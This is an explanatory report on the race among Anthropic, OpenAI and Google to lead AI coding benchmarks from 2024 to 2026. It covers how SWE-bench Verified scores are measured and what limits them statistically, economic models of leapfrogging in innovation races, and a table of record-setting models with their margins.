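# Which AI lab leads in coding: changes of leader on benchmarks and in developer preference, 2024 to 2026

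## How a lead in AI coding is measured

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three American AI companies (or "labs"), compete to build the large language model that is best at writing, testing and repairing software. Since June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first place on the usual tests of these skills has passed back and forth among the three. This history could reflect a close race in which rivals keep catching up and overtaking, or one in which being ahead helps a lab get further ahead. Choosing between these readings requires a definition of a lead, which depends on how the tests work.

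Each lab offers its models to other companies through a programming interface and also inside its own coding agent. A coding agent is a program that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code for a developer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, left its trial phase in May 2025 with the launch of Claude 4, according to the company's *Introducing Claude 4*. OpenAI's agent is Codex. Google launched Antigravity in November 2025 and expanded it into a family of tools in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Antigravity turns into a full agentic development platform* (2026). Google's earlier command-line agent, Gemini CLI, stopped serving individual users on 18 June 2026, according to Real Python's *Google Antigravity*.

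### One task, from bug report to verdict

Much of the evidence since 2024 comes from a single benchmark, SWE-bench, and a cleaned-up version of it. Its tasks are taken from repairs to real software. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a well-made task from sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that its function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and included the error message and the few lines of code that caused the crash. The developers later fixed the fault and added a test for it.

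The model receives the text of the report, which is called an issue on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. It also receives the repository, which is all of the project's code, as it stood just before the developers repaired it. The model does not receive their repair or their test. It has to find the fault and submit a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.

Anthropic published a typical run on another task by an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model looked through the repository, wrote a small script that reproduced the bug, ran it, changed the source code and ran the script again to check whether the bug was fixed. It submitted its patch after 12 steps, but some other tasks took it more than 100.

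A grading program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass on the developers' repaired version. For `kernS`, the added line checks that the function turns the troublesome input into the right expression. The tests in the second set passed before the repair and must still pass after it, which catches patches that fix one fault but cause another. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test. Because the tests are hidden from the model, its patch can pass every check the model wrote and still fail.

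### SWE-bench Verified

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python repositories. They selected changes that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that altered the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. The average repository held 438,000 lines of code, and the average repair touched 33 of them, so finding the right place to edit is a large part of the work. Claude 2, the best model they tried, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

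Some of the tasks were nearly impossible. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required a deprecation warning with exact wording that the developers had chosen in a later discussion that wasn't shown to the model. To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers, who screened a sample of 1,699. Three of them judged each task, and a serious objection from any one removed it. The screening eliminated 68% of the sample. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators selected 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new benchmark, compared with 16% on the full one.

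The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow kind of work. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that nearly half come from the web framework Django and that 87% are bug fixes. The developers who screened the tasks estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. A lead on SWE-bench Verified is therefore a lead at small, clearly described repairs to well-known Python code, whereas newer benchmarks set longer and more varied tasks. The screening also missed some faulty tasks. Because all 500 are public, models may have seen the answers in training, a problem known as contamination.

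### What goes into a score

The resolve rate, listed as "% Resolved" on the SWE-bench leaderboard, is the share of tasks on which the model's patch passes all the tests. With 500 tasks, a one-point lead amounts to five tasks. Labs have sometimes left out tasks that would not run reliably on their machines. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch AI uses 484 in its own tests. The omissions seem to matter little. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out the 16 tasks it omits would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on the official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

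The harness, or scaffold, matters much more. A language model only produces text, so it needs this software to supply the issue, run the commands it writes and return the results. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. A published score therefore measures the model and harness together, and each lab picks the harness for its own announcements. For this reason, the SWE-bench team also runs every model in the same minimal harness, which has a command line and no other tools. The team warns that scores from the first and second versions of this harness may not be comparable.

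Recent models also have an effort setting, which controls how much text they can produce while thinking and acting before they finish. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of developer documentation, lists five levels from low to max. Most of the company's models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium. OpenAI and Google have their own scales, and "high" does not necessarily mean the same amount of computation at different labs. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 only matched the best SWE-bench Verified score of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, at medium effort, but beat it by 4.3 points at high effort. That margin is larger than many of the leads discussed in this report.

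Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets at each task. In a single-attempt score, the model submits one patch per task. A lab can instead let the model try each task several times and submit the most promising result. Anthropic reported both kinds of score for Claude 4. In its "high compute" runs, it generated several patches in parallel, discarded those that broke tests already visible in the repository, and used a separate scoring model to choose among the rest. This raised Claude Opus 4's score from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. The method is legitimate because the selection didn't use the hidden tests, but it takes several times the computation, and the result differs from what a developer gets by asking once. Comparing one lab's selected score with another's single-attempt score would show a lead of about seven points even if the models were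 equally good.

### Counting leads

A record is a score higher than any earlier score on the same benchmark. A lead spell is the time from the day a model or firm takes first place to the day another takes it.

The number and length of leads depend heavily on whether one counts models or firms. Suppose firm A releases a model that scores 70% in January and another that scores 74% in April, and firm B passes both with 76% in July. The lead has changed twice among models, after three months each time, but only once between firms, after six months. Labs replace their own best models so often that counting only models would show frequent changes in almost any period, even one in which a single firm was never behind.

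The margin is the gap between the leading model and the best model from a rival firm, so other models from the leader's own firm don't count. The launch table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, lists Fable 5.2 at 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of difficult coding tasks. Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 came second at 45.5%, and the best outside model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 42.8%, so the margin is 6.3 points rather than 3.6. Test conditions are also hard to keep equal. In the same row, Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at its second-highest effort level and listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, although most of the table compares models at their highest available settings.

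A lead starts on the day the public can use the model, not the day the lab announces it. Models that a lab has announced but withheld go in a separate note, because they show what the lab can already do. The distinction mostly didn't matter until April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. Counting from that release would credit Anthropic with a lead about two months before most developers could benefit from it. By 9 June, according to Anthropic, anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, remained restricted. A model can also become unavailable after release, as when Anthropic temporarily suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

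For scores, the rule is to compare single attempts with single attempts.

### How much of a margin is luck

A resolve rate is an estimate. The 500 tasks stand in for all the similar repairs that developers might want, and another 500 of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the likely size of that difference, the standard error, when each answer is simply right or wrong:

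SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a resolve rate p measured on n tasks is √(p(1 − p) / n). For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The conventional 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the score is compatible with a true rate from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

Comparing two scores combines two such errors. If the measurements are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of roughly five points (25 tasks) or more.

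Comparing the models task by task reduces the error in the measured difference. Both models face the same 500 tasks and tend to fail on the same ones, so part of the error from the choice of tasks affects both scores equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In Miller's notation, the variance (the square of the standard error) of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B). The covariance, Cov(A, B), is larger the more the two models succeed and fail on the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured the effect across pairs of systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference was about as large as that of one model's score alone. For scores near 80%, this lowers the standard error of the difference from 2.5 points to 1.8, and the threshold from five points to about three and a half.

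A one-point margin is still well short of statistical significance. If model A resolves 405 of 500 tasks and model B resolves 400, a standard error of 1.8 points corresponds to about 81 tasks that only one model resolves, 43 by A and 38 by B. A fair coin tossed 81 times would give a split at least that uneven more often than not.

Part of this noise arises because the same model can resolve a task on one run and miss it on the next. *evalci: A Python Library for Statistically Rigorous Comparison of Language Model Evaluations* (2026) notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Wang found that this run-to-run noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of tasks. Averaging over repeated runs reduces run-to-run noise without raising the score, as picking the best of several attempts would.

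The figure of 1.8 points may also be too low. The formula treats the tasks as independent draws, but nearly half of them come from Django, and a model that is good at Django tasks may do well on many of them. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping made the standard error up to three times as large on some tests with related questions. Wang's figures do not include that correction.

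Outsiders often cannot make even the paired comparison, because launch announcements typically give a total score without task-by-task results. Anthropic called Claude Opus 4 the world's best coding model in May 2025. Beebom's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Set a New Benchmark* reported a score of 72.5% for Opus 4 and 72.1% for OpenAI's codex-1. That is a difference of two tasks in 500. Even under Wang's more favourable rule, the standard error at these scores is about two points, so the gap would have had to be nearly four points to pass the usual test of significance.

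## What economic theory predicts about leapfrogging and runaway leads

A long series of leads can show whether rivals keep catching up or the leader is pulling away, but we can learn little from one narrow lead. Economists have modelled such races since around 1980, usually as two firms competing for a patent. In some models the firm that falls behind gives up or drops further back, while in others it catches up and the firms trade places. The predictions differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about copying, secrecy and profits.

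### How a small head start can end a race

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, asked when a patent race stays competitive and when it becomes a monopoly. In their simplest case, two firms do research at the same fixed pace and cost, but one starts slightly earlier. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends on its experience, the total time it has spent on research. The patent is valuable enough to cover one firm's research costs but not both firms'.

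The late starter drops out immediately, however small the other firm's head start. Economists call this ε-preemption, where ε is an arbitrarily small amount. If both firms kept going, they would gain experience at the same rate, so the early starter would always have more. It would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival, and it would never quit after that. The late starter would be losing money at that point and would have to leave. Discovery is random, so the late starter could win by luck before then, but the chance isn't worth the cost. Both firms can foresee this, so the late starter has no reason to begin.

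This result depends on the follower being unable to leapfrog, which means moving directly from behind into the lead. Fudenberg and colleagues also model research with two stages, a preliminary invention followed by a patentable design. A firm with less experience can then make the preliminary invention first, which gives it better prospects than its rival. Both firms may therefore compete in the first stage, and the early favourite may eventually quit.

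Secrecy also makes leapfrogging possible. In another version, each firm can advance one or two steps per period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Neither firm sees the other's move until the period ends. A follower that is two or more steps behind gives up. If the firms are level and the finish is close enough, both take two steps. When the gap is a single step, both firms have to keep the number of steps they take unpredictable. If the follower knew the leader would take only one step, it would take two and draw level, but if it knew the leader would take two, it would give up and the leader would no longer need to hurry.

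Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 8 and a sprint of two steps costs 20. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two, and a coin toss decides a tie. If the leader takes a single step with probability p, the follower earns an average of 50p − 20 by sprinting, so it is indifferent between sprinting and quitting when p = 0.4. The leader can guarantee itself 80 by sprinting. If it takes one step instead, it gets 92 when the follower quits and an average of 42 when the follower sprints. These average 80 if the follower quits 76% of the time. The follower therefore draws level with probability 0.24 × 0.4, or about 10%. If firms could see each other's progress sooner, a follower could close only a smaller gap, and with no delay any lead would decide the race.

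### Whether the leader or the follower works harder

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds uncertainty about how long research takes. It finds that the leader puts in more effort than the follower and that effort increases as the gap narrows. The follower can still get lucky, but it tends to fall further behind.

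Economists call a race in which the leader works harder increasing dominance, and one in which the firm behind works harder action-reaction. Both terms have had several meanings. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, applies them to effort, so a race can show increasing dominance in his sense even if the leader is unlucky and falls behind. Benchmark scores measure results, not effort, so the two patterns are harder to tell apart in AI coding.

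Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, studied when the gap between two firms grows or shrinks, and found that the race tends to move in the direction that raises their combined payoff, meaning their profits minus the cost of their efforts. Suppose a leader earns 10, a follower earns 1 and two level firms earn 4 each. If the next advance decides whether the leader keeps its position or the follower draws level, the leader has 6 at stake (10 − 4) and the follower only 3 (4 − 1), so the leader has more reason to work hard. If level firms earned 6 each, the leader would have 4 at stake and the follower 5, so the follower would have more reason to work hard. In general, the leader has more at stake when the combined profit of a leader and a follower exceeds that of two level firms.

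Effort costs complicate this. Budd and colleagues found cases in which the follower works harder even though every other influence favours the leader, because the firms' efforts and expectations about the race reinforce each other.

Doraszelski's model also produces action-reaction, but through accumulated knowledge. In most earlier models, a firm's past research doesn't affect its current chance of success within a stage. Doraszelski gave each firm a stock of knowledge, z, which grows with its current effort, u, and can wear away over time. The firm's rate of discovery is λu + γz^ψ, where λ and γ set how much current effort and accumulated knowledge contribute, and ψ sets how quickly the benefit of knowledge rises. A firm with a large stock has a good chance of success even with less effort, so it tends to cut its spending, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Early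 in the race, the follower may still work less if each addition to knowledge raises the rate of discovery by more than the one before.

Doraszelski compares this with the race to sequence the human genome. After the company Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sped up its work. Celera had started as the underdog but still finished a draft first.

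### A race taken one step at a time

A patent race ends when somebody wins the patent. Competition among AI labs has no such end, so models with an endless series of innovations fit it better. In one such model, from *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000), a follower cannot leapfrog the leader and must draw level before it can compete to get ahead. They note that their main results would hold even if a successful follower landed slightly ahead instead of level. The difference is important for a history of who led when, however, because leapfrogging changes the leader in one release, without the period of equality that step-by-step innovation requires.

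*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) uses the simplest version, in which two firms are always either level or one step apart. If the leader advances again, the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology and stays one step behind. The leader would gain nothing from the advance, so it does no research.

Three rates describe how the firms move between these positions. Each level firm innovates at rate n₀. A follower innovates at rate n₋₁ and also catches up by copying, at no cost, at rate h. A rate of 1 per year means a firm takes a year on average to innovate or copy. For AI labs, copying would include learning from published research or from using a released model.

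Let μ₀ be the share of time that the firms spend level. Either firm can break a tie, so ties end at rate 2n₀. Gaps close at rate n₋₁ + h. Over a long period, the firms must leave equality as often as they return to it:

μ₀ × 2n₀ = (1 − μ₀) × (n₋₁ + h)

Solving for μ₀ gives

μ₀ = (n₋₁ + h) / (n₋₁ + h + 2n₀)

If two level firms each innovate at a rate of 1 per year, a tie lasts six months on average. If a follower innovates at a rate of 0.5 and imitation is slow (h = 0.5), a gap lasts 12 months on average, so the firms are level for 6 months out of every 18, or a third of the time. With fast imitation (h = 3.5), a gap lasts three months on average and the firms are level two thirds of the time.

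This calculation holds research rates fixed, but firms would change their effort as copying became easier. To include that response, let the cost of research at rate n be n²/2, and let V₁, V₀ and V₋₁ be the long-run values of leading, being level and trailing. A firm raises its research rate until the cost of slightly more speed, n, equals the value of the step it would gain. This gives n₀ = V₁ − V₀ and n₋₁ = V₀ − V₋₁. Let π₁ be the leader's profit and π₀ the profit of each level firm, while the follower earns nothing. If firms value future profits as much as present ones, profit minus research cost plus the expected change in value must come to the same amount in every position:

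- Leading: π₁ − (n₋₁ + h)n₀
- Level: π₀ + n₀² − n₀n₋₁ − n₀²/2
- Trailing: (n₋₁ + h)n₋₁ − n₋₁²/2

Setting the amount for leading equal to the amount for being level gives n₀²/2 + hn₀ = π₁ − π₀. Setting the amount for being level equal to the amount for trailing gives a similar equation for n₋₁. The solutions are

n₀ = √(h² + 2(π₁ − π₀)) − h

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁) − h − n₀

The table gives these for a leader's profit of 0.5 and a level firm's profit of 0.125. The last column is the rate, μ₀ × 2n₀, at which a level firm moves ahead and sets a new record.

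| Imitation rate, h | Research rate when level, n₀ | Research rate when behind, n₋₁ | Share of time level | New records per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 24% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 64% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 93% | 0.23 |

Easier copying discourages research by both the leader and the follower, because leads don't last as long and a follower can catch up by waiting. But it also keeps the firms level more of the time, and only level firms set records. Moving from slow to moderate imitation therefore raises the number of records slightly, while very fast imitation reduces it. Aghion, Harris and colleagues also found, in their larger model where the gap has no limit, that a little imitation almost always speeds up growth and a lot slows it down. Labs with nearly equal scores might therefore be racing hard or mainly copying each other.

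### Escaping competition

The gain from moving ahead, π₁ − π₀, depends on how fiercely level firms compete. They have little reason to break away if they can keep prices high, but if they undercut each other until neither makes a profit, a firm can earn money only by taking the lead. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues call this incentive the escape-competition effect. A follower, by contrast, does less research when competition between level firms is fierce, because catching up would bring it little profit.

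Which effect matters more depends on how often firms are level, which depends on competition. When competition is weak, level firms are slow to break away and spend a lot of time level, so more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is already fierce, firms break away quickly and followers are slow to catch up. One firm is then ahead most of the time, and more competition slows innovation. The rate of innovation can therefore rise and then fall as competition increases, in an inverted U.

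With an imitation rate of 0.3 and the leader's profit unchanged, the firms are level 42% of the time if they collude fully when level, and 27% of the time if they compete away all their profit when level. The innovation rate peaks between these two extremes, when the firms are level a third of the time, but the peak is only about 2% higher than the rate at either extreme. With an imitation rate of 0.1, more competition always slows innovation.

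Aghion, Bloom and colleagues looked for the inverted U in data on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, covering 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by profit margins. As competition increased, innovation rose and then fell. Innovation can itself change how competitive an industry is, so they also used policy changes such as privatisations and the European single market to isolate the effect of competition, and again found an inverted U. Technological gaps between firms were also wider in more competitive industries, as the model predicts. A long lead in AI coding would therefore be compatible with fierce competition for customers.

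### What happened in disk drives

*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that, among makers of computer disk drives, firms that trailed the leader innovated more. These manufacturers competed for decades to fit more data onto a disk, which gives researchers a clear measure of who was ahead. The study controlled for technological opportunity, financing constraints and the entry and exit of firms, any of which could make followers look more innovative than leaders. The pattern was weaker where strategic rivalry probably mattered less, as when firms made drives for their own use or many new firms were entering.

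A common explanation for leapfrogging is that a leader's new product takes some sales from its own existing products, whereas a follower's takes sales from others. Igami, an economist at Yale, estimated this effect using data on disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998. It explained at least 51% of established firms' delay in adopting innovations relative to new entrants, even though the established firms had lower costs and strong reasons to move first.

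*Differentiation, Variation and Selection*, a study of disk-drive makers worldwide from 1965 to 1998, also found that each year's leaders were less likely to innovate the next year than the firms just behind them. Firms far behind survived longer than a winner-take-all race would suggest. Still, the density of firms' drives evolved much like a random process in which the leader has an advantage but can lose the lead.

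Other evidence favours leaders more clearly. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* reports that leadership persisted in mature generations of disk drives, while small firms brought their own innovations to market mainly in new or young generations. Thompson and Kuhn (2017) studied patent races across many industries and found that winning a race causes a firm to do more follow-on innovation. They used a regression-discontinuity design, which estimates an effect by comparing cases just on either side of a cutoff. The disk drive industry therefore shows that followers can catch up, but not that they will in every industry or at every stage of a technology.

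### Where AI labs differ from the firms in the models

Most of these models have two firms, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all competed for first place in coding. A third firm shortens leads even if no firm works harder. Suppose a single rival would take 12 months on average to catch up, and its chance of doing so stays constant over time. With two such rivals working independently, the first to catch up would take six months on average. The step-by-step model also assumes that no new firms enter.

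The economic models usually rank firms on a single scale. A coding model can be better at long tasks but slower or more expensive, so two labs can lead at once on different measures. Harris and Vickers also studied a race in two dimensions and found that the leader works hardest there too, but only under certain conditions. Gottinger (2001), in *Technological Races in Global Industries*, distinguishes followers that try to take the lead from those content to stay near it, a strategy he calls frontier-sticking. Leapfrogging should be more common where being first pays much better than being close. A lab that sells a cheaper model scoring just below the record may be making a reasonable choice rather than losing.

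Labs also know more about their own unreleased models than their rivals do. Claude Mythos Preview was a partial exception, because Anthropic announced it while initially limiting access to selected organisations. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models races in which each firm's private information changes over time, for example as it improves an innovation. In the race that Fudenberg and colleagues studied, such secrecy lets a follower catch up before the leader can respond.

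Labs also choose their release dates. In the step-by-step model, innovations arrive at random and take effect immediately, but a lab can delay a finished model or rush one out after a rival's launch. Release schedules alone can make labs appear to leapfrog each other. Suppose two labs improve at the same steady pace and each releases a model every six months, with one lab's releases falling three months after the other's. Each new model beats the other lab's latest, so the lead changes every three months even though neither lab falls behind in its research.

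*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes different assumptions about how leads persist. Its formal model has three labs, each of which devotes a fixed share of its computing power to making its AI more capable, so a lab that falls behind never increases its share to catch up. More capable AI also speeds up research, by a factor of ten between the start and end of the modeled period, which helps a lab that is already ahead. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. A lead is impossible only if every lab publishes its findings immediately, so that all of them work from the same technology. These are assumptions in an illustrative scenario, not findings about how long leads last.

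### Four tests for the record

Gottinger proposed measuring races by how often each firm advances the frontier, how long it dominates, whether it innovates more when ahead or behind, and how close the firms are. Similar measures can distinguish the patterns in AI coding if they count leads by firm.

**Does the incumbent set the next record more often than its share of records implies?** With two equal firms, the incumbent never sets the next record under pure leapfrogging. In the simplest step-by-step model it does so half the time, because the follower draws level first and either firm is then equally likely to move ahead. Under runaway competition it does so more than half the time. When firms differ in strength, the rate to compare against is the sum of their squared shares of records. If three labs set 50%, 30% and 20% of records in random order, the incumbent would set the next one 38%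 of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04). Over 20 chances for the lead to change, luck alone could easily raise that to 55%, so only a large excess would be evidence of runaway competition. Even a large excess could mean that one lab had a good year for reasons unrelated to its lead.

**Are lead spells lengthening?** If the rates in the step-by-step model stay constant, lead spells vary in length but their average does not change. In the earlier example with fixed research rates and slow imitation, a gap and the tie that follows together last 18 months. The other firm takes the lead after half of these cycles, so the average spell is 36 months. With fast imitation, the average is 18 months. Steadily longer spells would suggest that leaders are becoming harder to displace. Labs may also start releasing models more often, which would shorten spells in months even if each leader survived more rival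 releases, so it helps to count those releases too.

In runaway competition, theory predicts that the leader's margin will grow. As scores approach 100%, however, the margin in percentage points can shrink even while the relative gap in failure rates widens. A leader that scores 84% against a rival's 80% fails on a fifth fewer tasks than the rival. At 97% against 95%, it fails on two fifths fewer, although its lead has halved from four points to two.

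If leading helps a firm stay ahead, its chance of losing first place in the next month should fall the longer it has led. In the step-by-step model, that chance starts at zero, because the follower has to draw level before it can overtake, and then rises towards a constant. A falling chance can also appear when some leads are stronger than others from the start. Suppose there are 100 leads, half with a 50% chance of ending each month and half with a 10% chance. In the first month 30% of them end, and in the second month 24% of the remaining leads do. The rate falls because half of the weaker leads have already ended, even though no individual lead has become safer. The current lead has to be treated separately because its final length is unknown, and counting it as finished would make leads look shorter than they are.

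## Scores the labs reported from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the end of 2025

By the labs' own scores on SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic led for 306 of the 435 days between 22 October 2024 and the end of 2025. OpenAI led for 118 days and DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, for 11. Google never clearly led, although one of its scores might have put it ahead for three weeks.

The table lists each model that set a record, using single-attempt scores and public release dates. Margins are those on release day. A dagger (†) marks margins below about four points, which sampling error could explain at these scores.

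| Model | Lab | Released | Score | Margin (points) | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | 22 Oct 2024 | 49.0% | 7.7 | 90 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 20 Jan 2025 | 49.2% | 0.2† | 11 |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 31 Jan 2025 | 49.3% | 0.1† | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 Feb 2025 | 62.3% | 13.0 | 51 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 69.1% | 6.8 | 30 |
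| codex-1 | OpenAI | 16 May 2025 | 72.1% | 9.8 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 22 May 2025 | 72.7% | 0.6† | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 5 Aug 2025 | 74.5% | 2.4† | 2 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 74.9% | 0.4† | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 29 Sep 2025 | 77.2% | 2.3† | 51 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 19 Nov 2025 | 77.9% | 0.7† | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 Nov 2025 | 80.9% | 3.0† | 37 by year end |

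Only four of the new leaders' twelve margins are too large to put down to chance, and all four date from before Claude 4.

### From a private test to a public one

When Anthropic launched the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, its main evidence that the model could handle longer coding tasks was a private test that required models to fix a bug or add a feature in an open-source project. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the model solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for the older Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic gave no scores for rival models, so the result shows improvement on its own earlier model but not a lead over other labs. On SWE-bench Verified, released that August, the same model scored 33.4% and GPT-4o scored 33.2%.

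Anthropic took a clear lead on 22 October. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports a score of 49.0% for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same name, price and speed. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September, scored 41.3%, so on these figures OpenAI had led for the previous six weeks. According to Anthropic, the best earlier system of any kind had reached 45%.

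Anthropic tested its upgraded model in a harness with only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files, and let the model decide each next step. Its engineers noticed that the model corrected itself more often than older ones and tried other solutions when one failed. OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason at length before replying, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. But it had not trained the model to run code or edit files, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers. They had to test it in Agentless, an open-source harness that didn't depend on those skills.

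OpenAI nearly closed the gap within two months, releasing a version of the full o1 to developers on 17 December with a score of 48.9%, a tenth of a point behind Claude (OpenAI, 2024). In January, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini narrowly passed both. Beebom's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet Unified Reasoning Model Before OpenAI* lists R1 at 49.2% and o3-mini, at high effort, at 49.3%. Four models from three labs were now within 0.4 points of each other, or two tasks in 500, so the 35 days that DeepSeek and OpenAI spent in first place that winter are better read as a tie.

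### The o3 preview

On 20 December 2024, three days after releasing o1 to developers, OpenAI announced o3 in a livestream. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* reports that OpenAI gave the model's score as 71.7%. o3 seemed to be far ahead of every other model. Its score was 22.7 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, a much larger gap than any in the table.

The public could not use o3 yet. Chief executive Sam Altman said selected outside researchers would test its safety first, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini*. He expected o3-mini by the end of January and o3 "shortly after that". OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, 117 days after the preview.

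Who led in these months depends on the date from which a lead is counted. If a lead began with the announcement, OpenAI would have led for 153 days, from 20 December until Claude 4 arrived on 22 May, and DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would never have led. Over the whole period, OpenAI would have led for almost as long as Anthropic, 211 days compared with 224.

The announcement date is useful evidence about research, since OpenAI evidently had a very strong model in December. But ranking labs by announcement date favors whichever lab publishes first. Anthropic may also have had better models in development that winter, but it published no scores for them.

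The o3 model that OpenAI released also differed slightly from the early version that produced the December score. The released model scored 69.1%, as CyberInsider reported when GPT-5 came out. That is 2.6 points lower, a difference small enough to be noise.

OpenAI gave each model up to five tries to produce a patch and averaged the results over three trials. It treats this as a single-attempt measure in the system card for o1, a report on the model's testing and safety. The model gets another try only if a run ends without a usable patch, not if its patch is wrong. Retries can still raise a score. If a model produces no usable patch in 10% of its runs and fixes 70% of the tasks when it does produce one, it would score 63% if every run counted, but about 70% with retries.

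OpenAI (2025) attributes o3's improvement to more reinforcement learning. The company used about ten times as much computation for this training and let the model use about ten times as much for thinking, and performance kept improving. It also trained o3 to decide when to use tools. Clever solutions to competition programming problems can be hard to check, so o3 often wrote a slow, simple program as well and compared the answers. It learned to do this in training, whereas OpenAI's engineers had built testing and selection steps by hand for an earlier system.

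### Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the release of o3

Anthropic broke the winter's tie on 24 February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users could ask for a quick answer or let think for longer. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* says the company put somewhat less weight on mathematics and competition problems than on the work businesses give to language models. OpenAI still put a lot of emphasis on competitions, and an early version of its o3 model outranked 99.8% of human entrants on the contest site Codeforces.

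Sources give three different scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Beebom gives 62.3%, Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* gives 63.7%, and Anthropic's *The best AI for developers* advertises 70.3%. The first two seem to be the same result. Anthropic ran 489 of the 500 tasks, and 63.7% of 489 equals 62.3% of 500 if the 11 missing tasks count as failures. The 70.3% comes from a more complex setup that generated several patches and chose one.

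Whether Google ever led depends on which of these scores one uses. On 25 March, Kavukcuoglu (2025) announced in *Gemini 2.5* that Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 63.8% "with a custom agent setup". This is 1.5 points above 62.3% and 0.1 points above 63.7%, but 6.5 points below 70.3%.

The announcement doesn't specify whether the custom setup made more than one attempt per task. It may have, since a later table from Google DeepMind lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.6% with a single attempt and 67.2% with several. The table of leads therefore omits the March score, which would give Google 22 days in first place and cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead from 51 days to 29.

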